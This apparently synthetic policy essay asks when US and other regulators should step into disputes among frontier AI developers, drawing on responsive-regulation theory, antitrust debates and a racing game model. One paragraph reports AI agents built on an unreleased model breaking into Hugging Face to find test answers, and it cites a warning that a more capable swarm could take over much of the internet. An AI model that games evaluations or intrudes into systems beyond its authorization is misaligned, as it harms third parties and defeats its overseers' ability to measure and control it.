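# When regulators should step into disputes between AI developers

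## What AI developers dispute and what a regulator can do

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They compete for the same customers, and each has a stake in how the others behave, because one company's accident can hurt people everywhere and lead to new laws for the whole industry. When developers disagree, a regulator can leave them to settle the dispute, help them agree, or impose a decision. US officials did all three to some extent during 2026.

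A dispute over safety presented them with that choice in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay on what he calls pacing, or deliberately slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take the first step alone, but the second required rivals to discuss how fast to build, and competition law restricts what rivals may agree. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, according to CBS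 News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI voiced support.

A day later Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied that the big American labs were forming a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he acknowledges the dangers, writing that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving, but he objects to a few dominant companies writing the safety rules while also setting the speed of the field. His main precedent is the credit rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three firms official status as bond raters and published no criteria by which a fourth could qualify. By his account, there were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial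 crisis. The regulator created the barrier in this example, so it is a warning about official help at least as much as about private deals.

Cohere has its own interests here. In April, Fortune (2026) described it as struggling to keep pace with the American leaders. A slowdown among the leaders might suit a company that is behind, but costly certification would not. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the leading labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for certification, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

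Amodei and Gomez both accept public rules, so they are closer than the word "cartel" suggests. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile piece in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei's view that regulating all US frontier companies would be the most effective way of pacing, since regulation also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), includes proposed principles for legislation. Gomez told a Toronto investment summit that the solutions would come from the public and government in consultation with industry, according to Karadeglia and Lord's *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). The two disagree about what the leading developers may arrange among themselves in the meantime, and about who should take part when officials write the rules.

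Officials in Washington took different positions within days. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to entry, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, the head of antitrust at the Department of Justice (DOJ), was more open. He offered to meet any frontier lab that wanted a meeting, said that none had yet asked, and said that the administration was considering new guidance, according to *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders instead wanted binding international safety rules, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. AI companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about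 a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### Four kinds of dispute

Cohere's complaint concerns who writes the common rules. Developers also dispute access to each other's products, copying, and how safely and how quickly they develop AI. Each kind of dispute harms different people.

An access dispute arises when one company needs something that another controls, such as a website, an app store or a programming interface. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity for using AI agents disguised as human users to enter its web store (Batt and Dinçer, 2025, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*). While such a dispute continues, the companies involved are the first to be harmed, since Perplexity may lose a product or Amazon may lose control of its own store. Customers are harmed next if platform owners can shut out every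 AI assistant but their own. People who use neither company's services have little at stake.

Copying disputes include trade-secret claims over improperly obtained code or methods, and disputes over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect Chinese competitors who distill their models in violation of their terms of service. The developer that paid for the original research bears most of the harm from copying. Customers may benefit for a while from cheaper imitations, but lose later if easy copying discourages investment. A court can usually estimate these losses in money, which makes a slow resolution more tolerable.

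Disputes over safety conduct and the pace of development can endanger people who may never have bought anything from an AI company. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI collaboration, to find answers to a test OpenAI had set them. The damage was small. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months of his writing, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such predictions irresponsible. But if Amodei is even partly right, the public would bear the harm from leaving the dispute unsettled, and compensation years later would repair little of it.

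Even where developers agree on the danger, they still dispute who should write the rules. By mid-July 2026 the heads of the three leading labs had each published a plan, and Axios compared them. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, which would start with voluntary reviews. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since worked on a body of this type. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries as well as companies. All three plans include independent testing. If the wrong people write the rules, competitors who had no say in them suffer first, and then customers, who have fewer products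 to choose from. The public suffers if the rules are weak, or if the dispute lasts so long that there are none.

A regulator can also place less trust in a settlement when the harm falls on third parties. Two companies can generally bargain over their own losses, but they have much less reason to bargain over anyone else's, and a deal that suits them both may itself injure their customers. A lack of open disputes between developers is therefore poor evidence that a regulator was right to stay out.

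### Disputes and coordination failures

In a dispute in the strict sense, one party makes a claim against another, and a third party can decide between them. For example, Amazon wants Perplexity's agents out of its store, and the two companies disagree about whether Perplexity has a right to send them.

In a coordination failure, no developer has done anything wrong. Suppose every frontier developer would prefer that all of them slow down. The first to slow loses customers to the rest and hardly reduces the danger, because the others carry on. Each therefore waits, and an agreement that would benefit them all never starts. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including senior executives, described roughly this position when they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,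 and Meta*). They wanted help with a shared problem, not a ruling against a rival. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes lab employees who acknowledged that month "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

A verdict, an order or a negotiated licence can end a dispute proper. In a coordination failure, there is nothing for a verdict to settle, and each developer needs assurance that the others will move too. Officials can provide some of that assurance by convening all the developers at once or by making clear that their talks are lawful. Outside inspectors can confirm that each company keeps its word, which is the job Amodei gives to his embedded evaluators. If these measures fail, a legislature can bind every developer from the same date.

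A regulator that mistakes one situation for the other can do damage. Inviting two companies to seek common ground is a poor response when one profits from shutting the other out, because that company benefits from every month of talks. Prosecuting a company for failing to slow down first would leave its rivals' incentives unchanged.

The labs also may not face a coordination failure at all. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* sets out the views of several past and present enforcers, including Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the DOJ's antitrust division, who argues that AI companies need not coordinate to deliver safe products. On this view, each lab could be cautious alone but would prefer that its competitors accept the same disadvantages. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else gives his argument some support. However, the argument is stronger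 for the safety of a company's own products than for the pace of development. If the danger comes from whichever developer moves fastest, a company cannot remove it by slowing down on its own.

Cohere's quarrel is difficult because it combines a coordination failure with a dispute proper. The large labs say they face the first, but their proposed fix, an agreement on standards and speed, gives everyone outside it a grievance and so creates the second. Some paying subscribers have already sued over the alleged slowdown deal. An official who helps the labs agree has to consider who is left out of the talks.

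### The available responses

Voluntary coordination means that developers settle a common problem by agreement, pledge or shared standard, with no legal duty to do so. A developer can leave if it finds the arrangement inconvenient. Developers coordinate in this way when they exchange information about distillation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also lists joint safety testing and pooling resources, and warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even plainly beneficial collaboration.

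A regulator can facilitate by convening the parties, mediating, or publishing guidance on what the law allows, while leaving the outcome to them. Woodward's offer of a meeting is one example. Another is a 2014 statement in which the DOJ and the FTC explained that companies could share technical information about cyber threats without much antitrust risk. Amodei was asking for facilitation when he suggested that the government mediate the labs' talks "or at least enable" them. A waiver goes further than guidance because it removes a legal risk instead of explaining it, but it still doesn't compel anyone to act. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, consulted a panel of antitrust specialists. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance.

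Firm intervention means a binding act by a regulator, such as an order, a decision on the terms of a deal, a fine or a ban. PYMNTS reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, forced Anthropic to cut off international access to its newest models, Mythos and Fable. Officials can also build binding rules on the industry's own work. After that month's G7 summit, an article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, urged governments to accept the labs' offer of common standards and make them enforceable.

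A claimant can sue without the other side's agreement or a regulator's backing, as Amazon did and as the subscribers suing over the slowdown have done. Private litigation also limits the protection that facilitation can offer, because agency guidance governs only how the agency itself will enforce the law. A judge may find the guidance persuasive, as Mondaq observes, but private claimants can still sue over conduct that the agency chooses to leave alone.

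### Who can act

Competition authorities police agreements among rivals and abuses of market power. In the United States, the DOJ and the FTC enforce federal antitrust law, and state attorneys general also bring antitrust cases. The attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia have told the federal agencies that they oppose exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*, so informal federal approval of an agreement between developers would not settle the matter in every state. Competition authorities can judge whether developers may agree on a pace of development, but they are poorly placed to judge whether that pace is safe. One member of the Chamber of Commerce panel argued that weighing lost competition against safety benefits is outside the agencies' remit and expertise.

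Sector regulators supervise a single industry, such as banking or telecommunications, and regulate AI mainly through the companies in it. The European Commission's AI Office oversees the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine developers. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have been pressing for industry-led standards in the EU, developed alongside government oversight.

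The United States has no general AI statute. Federal agencies use powers Congress gave them for other purposes, such as controlling exports, and Axios described the government's two moves against frontier models in the summer of 2026 as improvised. Some states have gone ahead with their own laws. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of those laws called recent incidents a warning shot.

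None of these bodies is used to the speed of the technology. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 for monopolising social networking and lost in November 2025, when the judge found that Meta by then competed with TikTok and YouTube. Amodei's warning covered the next six to twelve months. Acting too quickly can also do harm. If Gomez is right about the rating agencies, one hurried designation protected three firms for 25 years. A regulator therefore needs to know what evidence should lead it to help developers instead of leaving them alone, what evidence should lead it to compel them, and how long it can safely wait at each point.

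## The least-intrusive-first rule and the steps it climbs

As a rule of thumb, many regulators try the mildest measure that could work and move to a stronger one only if it fails. A mild measure imposes little burden when it is enough, and if it fails, the regulator learns something about the companies it is dealing with. Moving to a stronger measure is called escalation.

The best-known academic case for this least-intrusive-first rule is *Responsive Regulation*, by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite (1992). They wanted to end a long quarrel between people who thought companies obey the law only under threat and people who thought persuasion was enough. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls their model of enforcement arguably the most influential to emerge in recent years. Gunningham (2023) counts responsive regulation as one of seven strategies,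 alongside plain deterrence and risk-based regulation, in which inspectors concentrate on the firms that pose the greatest risks.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite picture a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, an inspector tries to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes civil fines, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. The layers narrow towards the top because the regulator should need them less often. The exact steps differ between industries.

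They draw another pyramid for whole industries. The state begins by letting an industry regulate itself. If the results are poor, it requires each firm to write its own rules, which officials approve and can enforce. The next step is government rules that leave punishment to officials' discretion, followed by rules with automatic punishment. This version fits frontier developers more closely, because their hardest disputes are about rules for all of them.

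One reason to begin with persuasion is that punishment takes time. A mining inspectorate that prefers to punish will spend more time in court than in mines. Another reason is that most executives want both to make money and to do the right thing, and which motive guides them can change from day to day, as Braithwaite concluded from fieldwork in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes. An inspector who opens with threats insults the people who meant to comply, and some of them start to resist. Companies then look for loopholes, and officials write narrower rules to close them. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Mine safety directors and directors of nursing would take an inspector aside to point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix.

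Ayres and Braithwaite add that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. AI fits that description well, so its rapid change is a reason for using gentle methods as well as a reason against them.

Persuasion alone fails with a company that knows it can cheat without penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow a solution from the political scientist John Scholz, who treated regulation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate. Here the firm chooses whether to comply or evade, and the regulator chooses whether to go easy or punish. When the same two players meet repeatedly, a strategy called tit-for-tat often does well. The regulator goes easy at first, punishes as soon as the firm evades, and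 goes easy again once the firm complies. A persistent evader can exploit the regulator's goodwill only once, and a firm that has evaded has a reason to start complying.

Scholz assumed that firms care only about money and Braithwaite assumed that they have mixed motives, but both arrived at tit-for-tat. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite (1989) argued that a policy is more likely to be sound when such different theories lead to it. That is somewhat reassuring, but he also wrote that it remained to be seen whether the idea would hold up empirically.

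Simple tit-for-tat has only two responses, and the pyramid adds steps between them to make threats believable. Some regulators can do little except withdraw a licence, and almost no official will take a television station off the air over a minor breach. Companies know this, so a regulator whose only penalty is catastrophic may get less cooperation than one with several smaller penalties. The intermediate steps can also remove the reward for delay, by raising penalties while a firm waits. Langbein and Kerwin, whose model Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, showed that when enforcement is a negotiation, a rational firm may hold out even against rules worth obeying, because waiting postpones the cost and may win concessions.

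A severe sanction at the top of the pyramid matters even if the regulator hardly ever uses it. A company at the base can see where continued refusal leads, which gives it a reason to settle early. Ayres and Braithwaite call an agency that is friendly from day to day but holds enormous powers a "benign big gun". They want the agency to keep those powers in the background, because people who hear constant threats stop asking what they ought to do and concentrate on winning. They also want it to give plenty of warning, and enough time to comply, before each escalation.

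They admit that persuasion works badly in two situations. A profit-seeking company that will deal with the regulator only once doesn't have to worry about future dealings. And a few owners resent regulation so much that they would rather lose the business than comply. Fines will not change their minds, so the regulator has to be able to stop them. The first problem mostly doesn't arise with frontier developers, because there are few of them and they will deal with the same officials for years.

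### Several instruments, and two exceptions

In 1998 Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky extended the pyramid in *Smart Regulation*, a book about environmental policy. Gunningham and Sinclair give a shortened version of its conclusions in *Designing Smart Regulation*. Like Ayres and Braithwaite, they prefer less interventionist measures, as long as those measures work. Such measures tend to be cheaper to run and cause less resentment, and they free inspectors to deal with companies that will not cooperate.

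They also make "interventionist" more precise by splitting it into prescription and coercion. Prescription is how much outsiders decide what a firm does, and coercion is how much pressure they put on it. A pollution tax is highly coercive because firms cannot avoid it, but it lets them choose how to respond. An industry code may have detailed instructions but little enforcement. So measures don't always fall in order from mild to severe. For AI developers, a legal duty to report serious incidents would be coercive but might prescribe very little, while a voluntary testing standard could run to hundreds of pages. A small company might well find the voluntary standard more burdensome, particularly if its customers came to expect it.

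The other extension lets a regulator move between enforcers as well as up its own list of sanctions, since industry bodies, insurers, banks and customers can also put pressure on a firm. The main example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American nuclear industry set up after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO taught, nagged and shamed its members, and most improved. Some did not, and after five years of frustration INPO turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close a plant. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017), in *Smart regulation*, credit the scheme's success to the Commission's backing, the "gorilla in the closet".

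INPO is an encouraging but limited precedent for the standards body that AI developers want to build. The nuclear regulator already had its strongest power when INPO needed help. Five years is also a long time to spend on laggards if their mistakes can hurt everyone.

Gunningham and Sinclair identify two exceptions to gradual escalation. The first is when there is a serious risk of catastrophic or irreversible damage, which may happen while the regulator is still finding out which step is strong enough. In that case they suggest imposing several measures at once. The second is when a regulator gets only one chance to influence a firm, as with small employers that inspectors rarely visit. Much of the argument about frontier AI is over whether the first exception applies.

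### Official habit and legal duty

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has adopted the rule almost word for word. Its *Policies and guidelines* (2023) commit it to "a bias against intervention" and to "the least intrusive regulatory methods" of achieving its objectives. In the sentence that states the bias, Ofcom also promises to be willing to intervene "promptly and effectively" where required. It also says that clear guiding principles are especially important because its sector changes quickly.

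Ofcom has continued to regulate despite this bias. It issued 75 major statements in 2025/26, of which 13 increased regulation and 5 reduced it, while most of the rest had mixed effects or changed nothing (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom attributes its growing volume of publications mainly to the UK's new online safety regime. This is consistent with its principles, under which it will intervene where a statute gives it a goal that markets alone cannot achieve. The bias therefore matters most where Parliament has left Ofcom a choice.

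For Ofcom, choosing the least intrusive method is largely a working habit. The *Communications Act 2003* requires it to have regard to the principles that regulation should be proportionate and "targeted only at cases in which action is needed". Having regard to a principle means taking it into account, which is weaker than a duty to follow it in every case. The phrase about least intrusive methods is Ofcom's own addition, and Ofcom's *Online safety enforcement guidance* sets it out next to the statutory duty. Under Ofcom's *Regulatory Enforcement Guidelines for investigations* (2025), staff may depart from the usual approach if they explain why. (Ofcom settles disputes between companies under a separate procedure.)

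EU law makes a similar preference a legal duty. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, which Rosanò quotes, forbids Union action that goes beyond what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties. According to the encyclopedia entry *Principle of Proportionality*, the Court of Justice spelled out the test in the 1989 case Schräder. A measure must be capable of achieving a legitimate aim. If several measures would do so, "the least onerous measure must be used", and the burden must not be out of proportion to the aim.

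A court can annul an EU measure that fails this test. A developer fined by the European Commission could therefore argue that a lighter measure would have been enough, and the Commission would have to respond. A company whose only complaint was that Ofcom had skipped a customary step would have a weaker case, provided that Ofcom had considered the matter and given its reasons.

Under EU law, the least onerous measure is the lightest one that would achieve the aim, so a regulator can start with a ban if nothing less would work. Neither the habit nor the duty obliges it to try a milder measure first and wait for that to fail. The argument for doing so is that officials often don't know in advance what will work, and a trial is a way to find out. That argument is stronger when a failure would show up quickly and little harm would occur in the meantime.

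### A ladder for disputes between developers

A regulator facing a dispute between AI developers can, in principle, respond in nine ways. An endorsed code is a set of industry rules that a regulator has formally approved. An interim measure is a temporary binding order meant to prevent harm until a case is decided. The times below are rough estimates for an agency that already has the necessary power.

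| Step | What the regulator must know | Power it needs | Time | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching | That a dispute exists, and whom it could hurt | None, but it needs staff who understand the technology | Continuous | Harm builds up out of sight |
| Convening | Who has a stake, including companies outside the leading group | None, though the companies need to know that the talks are lawful | Days to weeks | Everyone attends and nobody moves, or the parties agree at outsiders' expense |
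| Guidance | Which legal doubt is holding the companies back | Responsibility for the law in question | Weeks to months | Courts or other agencies read the law differently |
| Mediation | What each side wants and could give up | The consent of both sides | Weeks to months | One side profits from delay |
| Required disclosure | Which facts are missing, and who has them | A legal power to demand information | Weeks, or longer if a company objects | Answers arrive late or incomplete |
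| Endorsed code | What good practice is, and whether small firms can manage it | Authority to approve the code, and a penalty if it is to bind | Months to years | Leading firms write it to suit themselves, or it goes out of date |
| Binding decision | Enough to survive an appeal | Power to rule and to enforce the ruling | Months to years | The market moves on first |
| Interim measure | That a breach is plausible and the harm cannot wait | Power to give orders before a final finding | Days to weeks | The order hurts the side that turns out to be right |
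| Prohibition | That nothing milder would contain the harm | Power to ban, and the means to detect evasion | Days under emergency powers, years if it takes a new law | The activity moves elsewhere, or officials dare not act |

Even the gentler steps can take a while if the regulator consults properly. Ofcom ran 74 consultations in 2025/26, and 18 of them lasted ten weeks or more, not counting the time spent weighing the answers. The FTC's case against Meta, at the slow end, took five years, and the market had changed by the time it ended.

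The steps do not have to come in this order. An interim measure is coercive but temporary, and it is useful only if it comes early. If Amazon were about to shut a rival's AI agents out of its store, and a few months without access would put the rival out of business, a short order to keep the store open might do less damage than mediation. Regulators also should not wait for several other steps to fail before requiring disclosure, because they need the information to judge whether those steps are working. A regulator that relies on what companies choose to tell it may stay uninformed longest in the cases where it needs to act.

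Many disputes will use only some of the steps. Mediation, interim measures and binding decisions suit a dispute between two companies over access. They do little for a coordination failure, where the useful steps are meetings convened by the regulator, guidance, disclosure and, if those fail, a common rule.

A measure that barely burdens the parties to a dispute can still harm others. In Gomez's example, official status hardly intruded on the three credit rating agencies that received it, but by his account it kept competitors out. An official who ranks measures from mild to severe should therefore count their effects on companies and customers outside the dispute. By that standard, endorsing a code that only the largest developers can afford to follow may be more intrusive than ordering all developers to publish their test results.

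### Setting the terms of escalation in advance

Escalation works only if the regulator decides, before it tries the mild measure, what would count as failure, when it will check, and what it will do next. If it leaves any of these undecided, a company that wants to delay can usually do so.

Gunningham and Sinclair compare three environmental schemes that began with voluntary action by industry. The United States asked companies to cut greenhouse gas emissions and only implied that legislation might follow. New Zealand specified both the targets and the consequence of missing them, a carbon tax. Australia went furthest by writing the next step into law. If industry missed its targets for phasing out HCFCs, a group of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a system of tradeable quotas would begin automatically. Companies could still lobby to change the Australian law, but that is harder than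 persuading a minister to overlook a vague threat.

The Australian government also set the trigger for quotas well inside the limits it had accepted under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, so that it could act before breaking its commitments. Gunningham and Sinclair call this margin a buffer zone and recommend more than one source of warning, such as independent auditors, random inspections and whistleblowers.

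The same approach could apply to the access for outside evaluators that Amodei has proposed. Suppose all the leading developers promised to provide it. Officials could agree with them that the promise would count as broken if, six months later, any company had not let evaluators in, or if evaluators reported that they could not examine the models they needed to see. The agency would then issue a disclosure order under a power it already held. Without a deadline, every company could say that preparations were going well, and without an agreed test, they could argue indefinitely about what access means. If the agency had no power to issue the order, it would have to ask the legislature for that power, which could take years.

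In a fast-moving field, an automatic consequence that looked sensible when officials wrote it may be too weak, or aimed at the wrong thing, by the time it takes effect. As a compromise, officials could make the review automatic and keep some choice over the remedy, although any discretion gives companies something to lobby for.

### Evidence from nursing homes, tax offices and elsewhere

The early evidence for this influential theory was indirect. In the 1980s Grabosky and Braithwaite studied 96 Australian regulators and grouped them statistically by how they enforced the law. One group had huge powers and almost never used them. It included the Reserve Bank, which could take over banks, and the Broadcasting Tribunal, which could close stations. The benign big gun idea came from this group. But Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show how well the agencies achieved their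 goals. An agency may leave its powers unused because everyone obeys or because it is too timid to act.

The same study found that agencies were more cooperative when they regulated few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept dealing with the same firms, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Game theory predicts this, because both sides gain more from cooperating when they expect to deal with each other again. We would also expect this pattern if the industry had captured its regulator, meaning that officials had come to serve the companies they supervised. A regulator of frontier AI would probably meet all three conditions, because it would oversee only a handful of companies and need to hire people who had worked for them.

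For his nursing-home research, Braithwaite and his colleagues watched inspections in Australia and the United States and interviewed inspectors, managers and staff. They found that some homes put profit first, some put care first, and many met a minimum standard of care and then pursued profit. They did not estimate how common each type was. Profit-making homes often agreed to expensive improvements even in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. This is good evidence that persuasion can work. It also counts against the claim that persuasion must be backed by a severe sanction, though the homes that refused may have been the ones for which a sanction mattered.

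Tax offices supplied the next large body of research. The Australian Tax Office built its compliance model on the pyramid. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, explains that an authority people regard as legitimate can win most of them over by education and persuasion, because they know it has stronger powers. Researchers in this field sorted people's attitudes to authority into five types, including commitment, resistance, game-playing and complete disengagement. John Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, cites more than 100 working papers on tax and a 2016 systematic review of what deters corporate crime as evidence that the approach works. He notes that many of the tax papers rest on qualitative evaluations, which can show how taxpayers feel about an auditor and why, but are less able to show whether the same taxpayers would have paid more or less if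 the penalties had come first.

Psychology experiments give some support to keeping threats in the background. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a review of more than 50 studies in which rewards, surveillance or deadlines often weakened people's own motivation once the pressure was gone. Much of the experimental work they draw on involved children and college students, who are not much like the board members of an AI company.

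*Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who reversed the pyramid's usual order when they introduced new energy-efficiency requirements. They enforced strictly at the start, when nobody was sure how to comply, and relaxed once they knew how each firm behaved and what it planned to do. According to this account, starting strictly helped both sides get used to the rules. The case is interesting for AI because the rules were new and the regulators did not yet know whom they could trust.

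The top of the pyramid also has critics. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites findings that non-violent resistance to governments succeeds about twice as often as armed struggle, and concludes that the "benign big gun", a severe sanction held in reserve, fails as a general theory of social action. Fines and suspended licences are very different from armed struggle, so the result may not apply to companies, but it does show that having a harsher option in reserve is not always an advantage.

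On the whole, this evidence favours combining persuasion with credible penalties over relying on either alone. It is much less informative about whether a regulator should always start with the least intrusive step.

### Misread firms and missing steps

*Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), by Baldwin and Black of the London School of Economics, is the most thorough general critique. It draws on 50 interviews with staff of Defra, the UK department for the environment and food, in seven areas of its work. Its fisheries example shows how far practice can be from a tidy exchange between a regulator and a firm. Boats move around and can land their catch at many places, inspectors see only a small proportion of them, and nobody knows how many offences go undetected. A regulator cannot respond to misconduct it never sees, however well it has designed its list of sanctions.

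Baldwin and Black also doubt that firms always respond to the regulator. A company may be reacting mainly to its competitors or its industry's culture. A regulator that treats such a company as a willing partner in need of advice will waste time at the bottom of the pyramid. Baldwin and Black suggest that where officials can easily find out why firms are breaking the rules, they should choose the starting point accordingly. Braithwaite later moved some way towards this view. He kept negotiation as the first step but accepted that calculating firms need deterrence, and that incompetent or irrational ones may need to lose their licences. Sorting firms is difficult, however, and Baldwin and Black note that nursing-home research has questioned whether the reasons for breaking rules are so distinct.

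Competitive pressure makes frontier developers easy to misread in this way. An official could have a friendly, sincere conversation with every one of them and see no change, because competition is holding them back rather than a need to be persuaded.

Missing steps are a more practical problem. Legislators may never have given the regulator intermediate sanctions, or courts may set fines so low that companies treat them as a cost of business. Sometimes the only serious sanction is too severe to use, and officials may fear the political consequences of using it. The United States has something like this problem with AI. Officials can call meetings and publish guidance, or they can act as drastically as they did against Anthropic in June 2026. Without a general AI statute, they have few steps designed to fall in between. Developers can reasonably guess that a moderate failure to cooperate will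 bring no response, and they cannot easily predict what would bring a drastic one.

Companies that answer to several regulators may get contradictory signals, which Baldwin and Black call regulatory "white noise". In September 2026, for example, FTC and DOJ officials responded so differently to the idea of an antitrust exemption that a developer could hardly tell whether talking to its rivals would count as cooperation or as an offence.

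Baldwin and Black also raise a fairness objection, which they take from the legal scholar Karen Yeung. Under tit-for-tat, the penalty depends more on how a company behaves towards the regulator than on how much harm it has done. A developer that caused a serious accident and apologised at once could receive a lighter penalty than one that fought a trivial complaint. Published guidelines can limit this, but they remove some of the flexibility that made the approach attractive. Close cooperation also increases the risk of regulatory capture. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public interest groups a formal place in the process, though critics ask whom such groups would represent and whether they would cause gridlock.

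Baldwin and Black want regulators to consider, besides whether a firm complies, how the firm thinks, the institutions around the regulator, how different tools interact, whether the regime is achieving its aims, and how all of these are changing. That is a lot to ask of an agency with limited staff, and Baldwin and Black themselves raise the concern that it may be impractical. An AI regulator short of staff could reasonably prioritize checking its own performance, because the pyramid depends on somebody noticing when a gentle measure has failed.

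## Why voluntary coordination holds or fails

The least intrusive thing a regulator can do in a dispute between AI developers is to let them settle it themselves. Whether that is wise depends partly on whether their agreement would last. Game theory explains why such agreements break down, and the American chemical and nuclear industries have both tried to regulate themselves, with very different results.

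### A racing game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back, by testing a new model for longer before release, or to race. The table shows A's payoff first and B's second, and the payoffs include everything the companies care about.

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, between two companies instead of a company and its regulator. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each company still does better by breaking its promise. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate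 Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Anthropic gave this kind of reason for dropping a unilateral safety commitment, saying that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Racing past a cautious rival is worth 2 more to a developer than holding back, so an expected penalty of more than 2 for racing makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. If the penalty is between 1 and 2, each developer would still race against a cautious rival but would hold back against a racing one, so the likely result is that one races and the other holds back. If the danger comes from whichever developer moves fastest, the public gains little from a penalty of that size.

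The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. With a detection chance of 0.25, the fine has to exceed 8, which is more than the racer's whole payoff of 5. With a chance of 0.05, it has to exceed 40. Fines that large could bankrupt a company, and past that point a larger fine adds no deterrence. Better detection may be more practical, since raising the chance to 0.5 lowers the necessary fine to just over 4. If inspectors catch a quarter of the racers but also wrongly punish one honest developer in twenty, the fine has to exceed 10, because only the difference between the two rates deters racing.

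Developers can sometimes sustain cooperation without a fine because they face each other repeatedly. Suppose both hold back until one of them races, after which both race in every round. The one that races first gets 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Holding back is then worthwhile if each developer values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, that threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Repetition therefore helps most when companies quickly find out what their rivals are doing and expect many more rounds. A developer that believes its next model will decide the contest has little reason to care about later rounds.

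### How rivalry and information change the risk

Real developers can choose how much safety to give up, and there are more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both features. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

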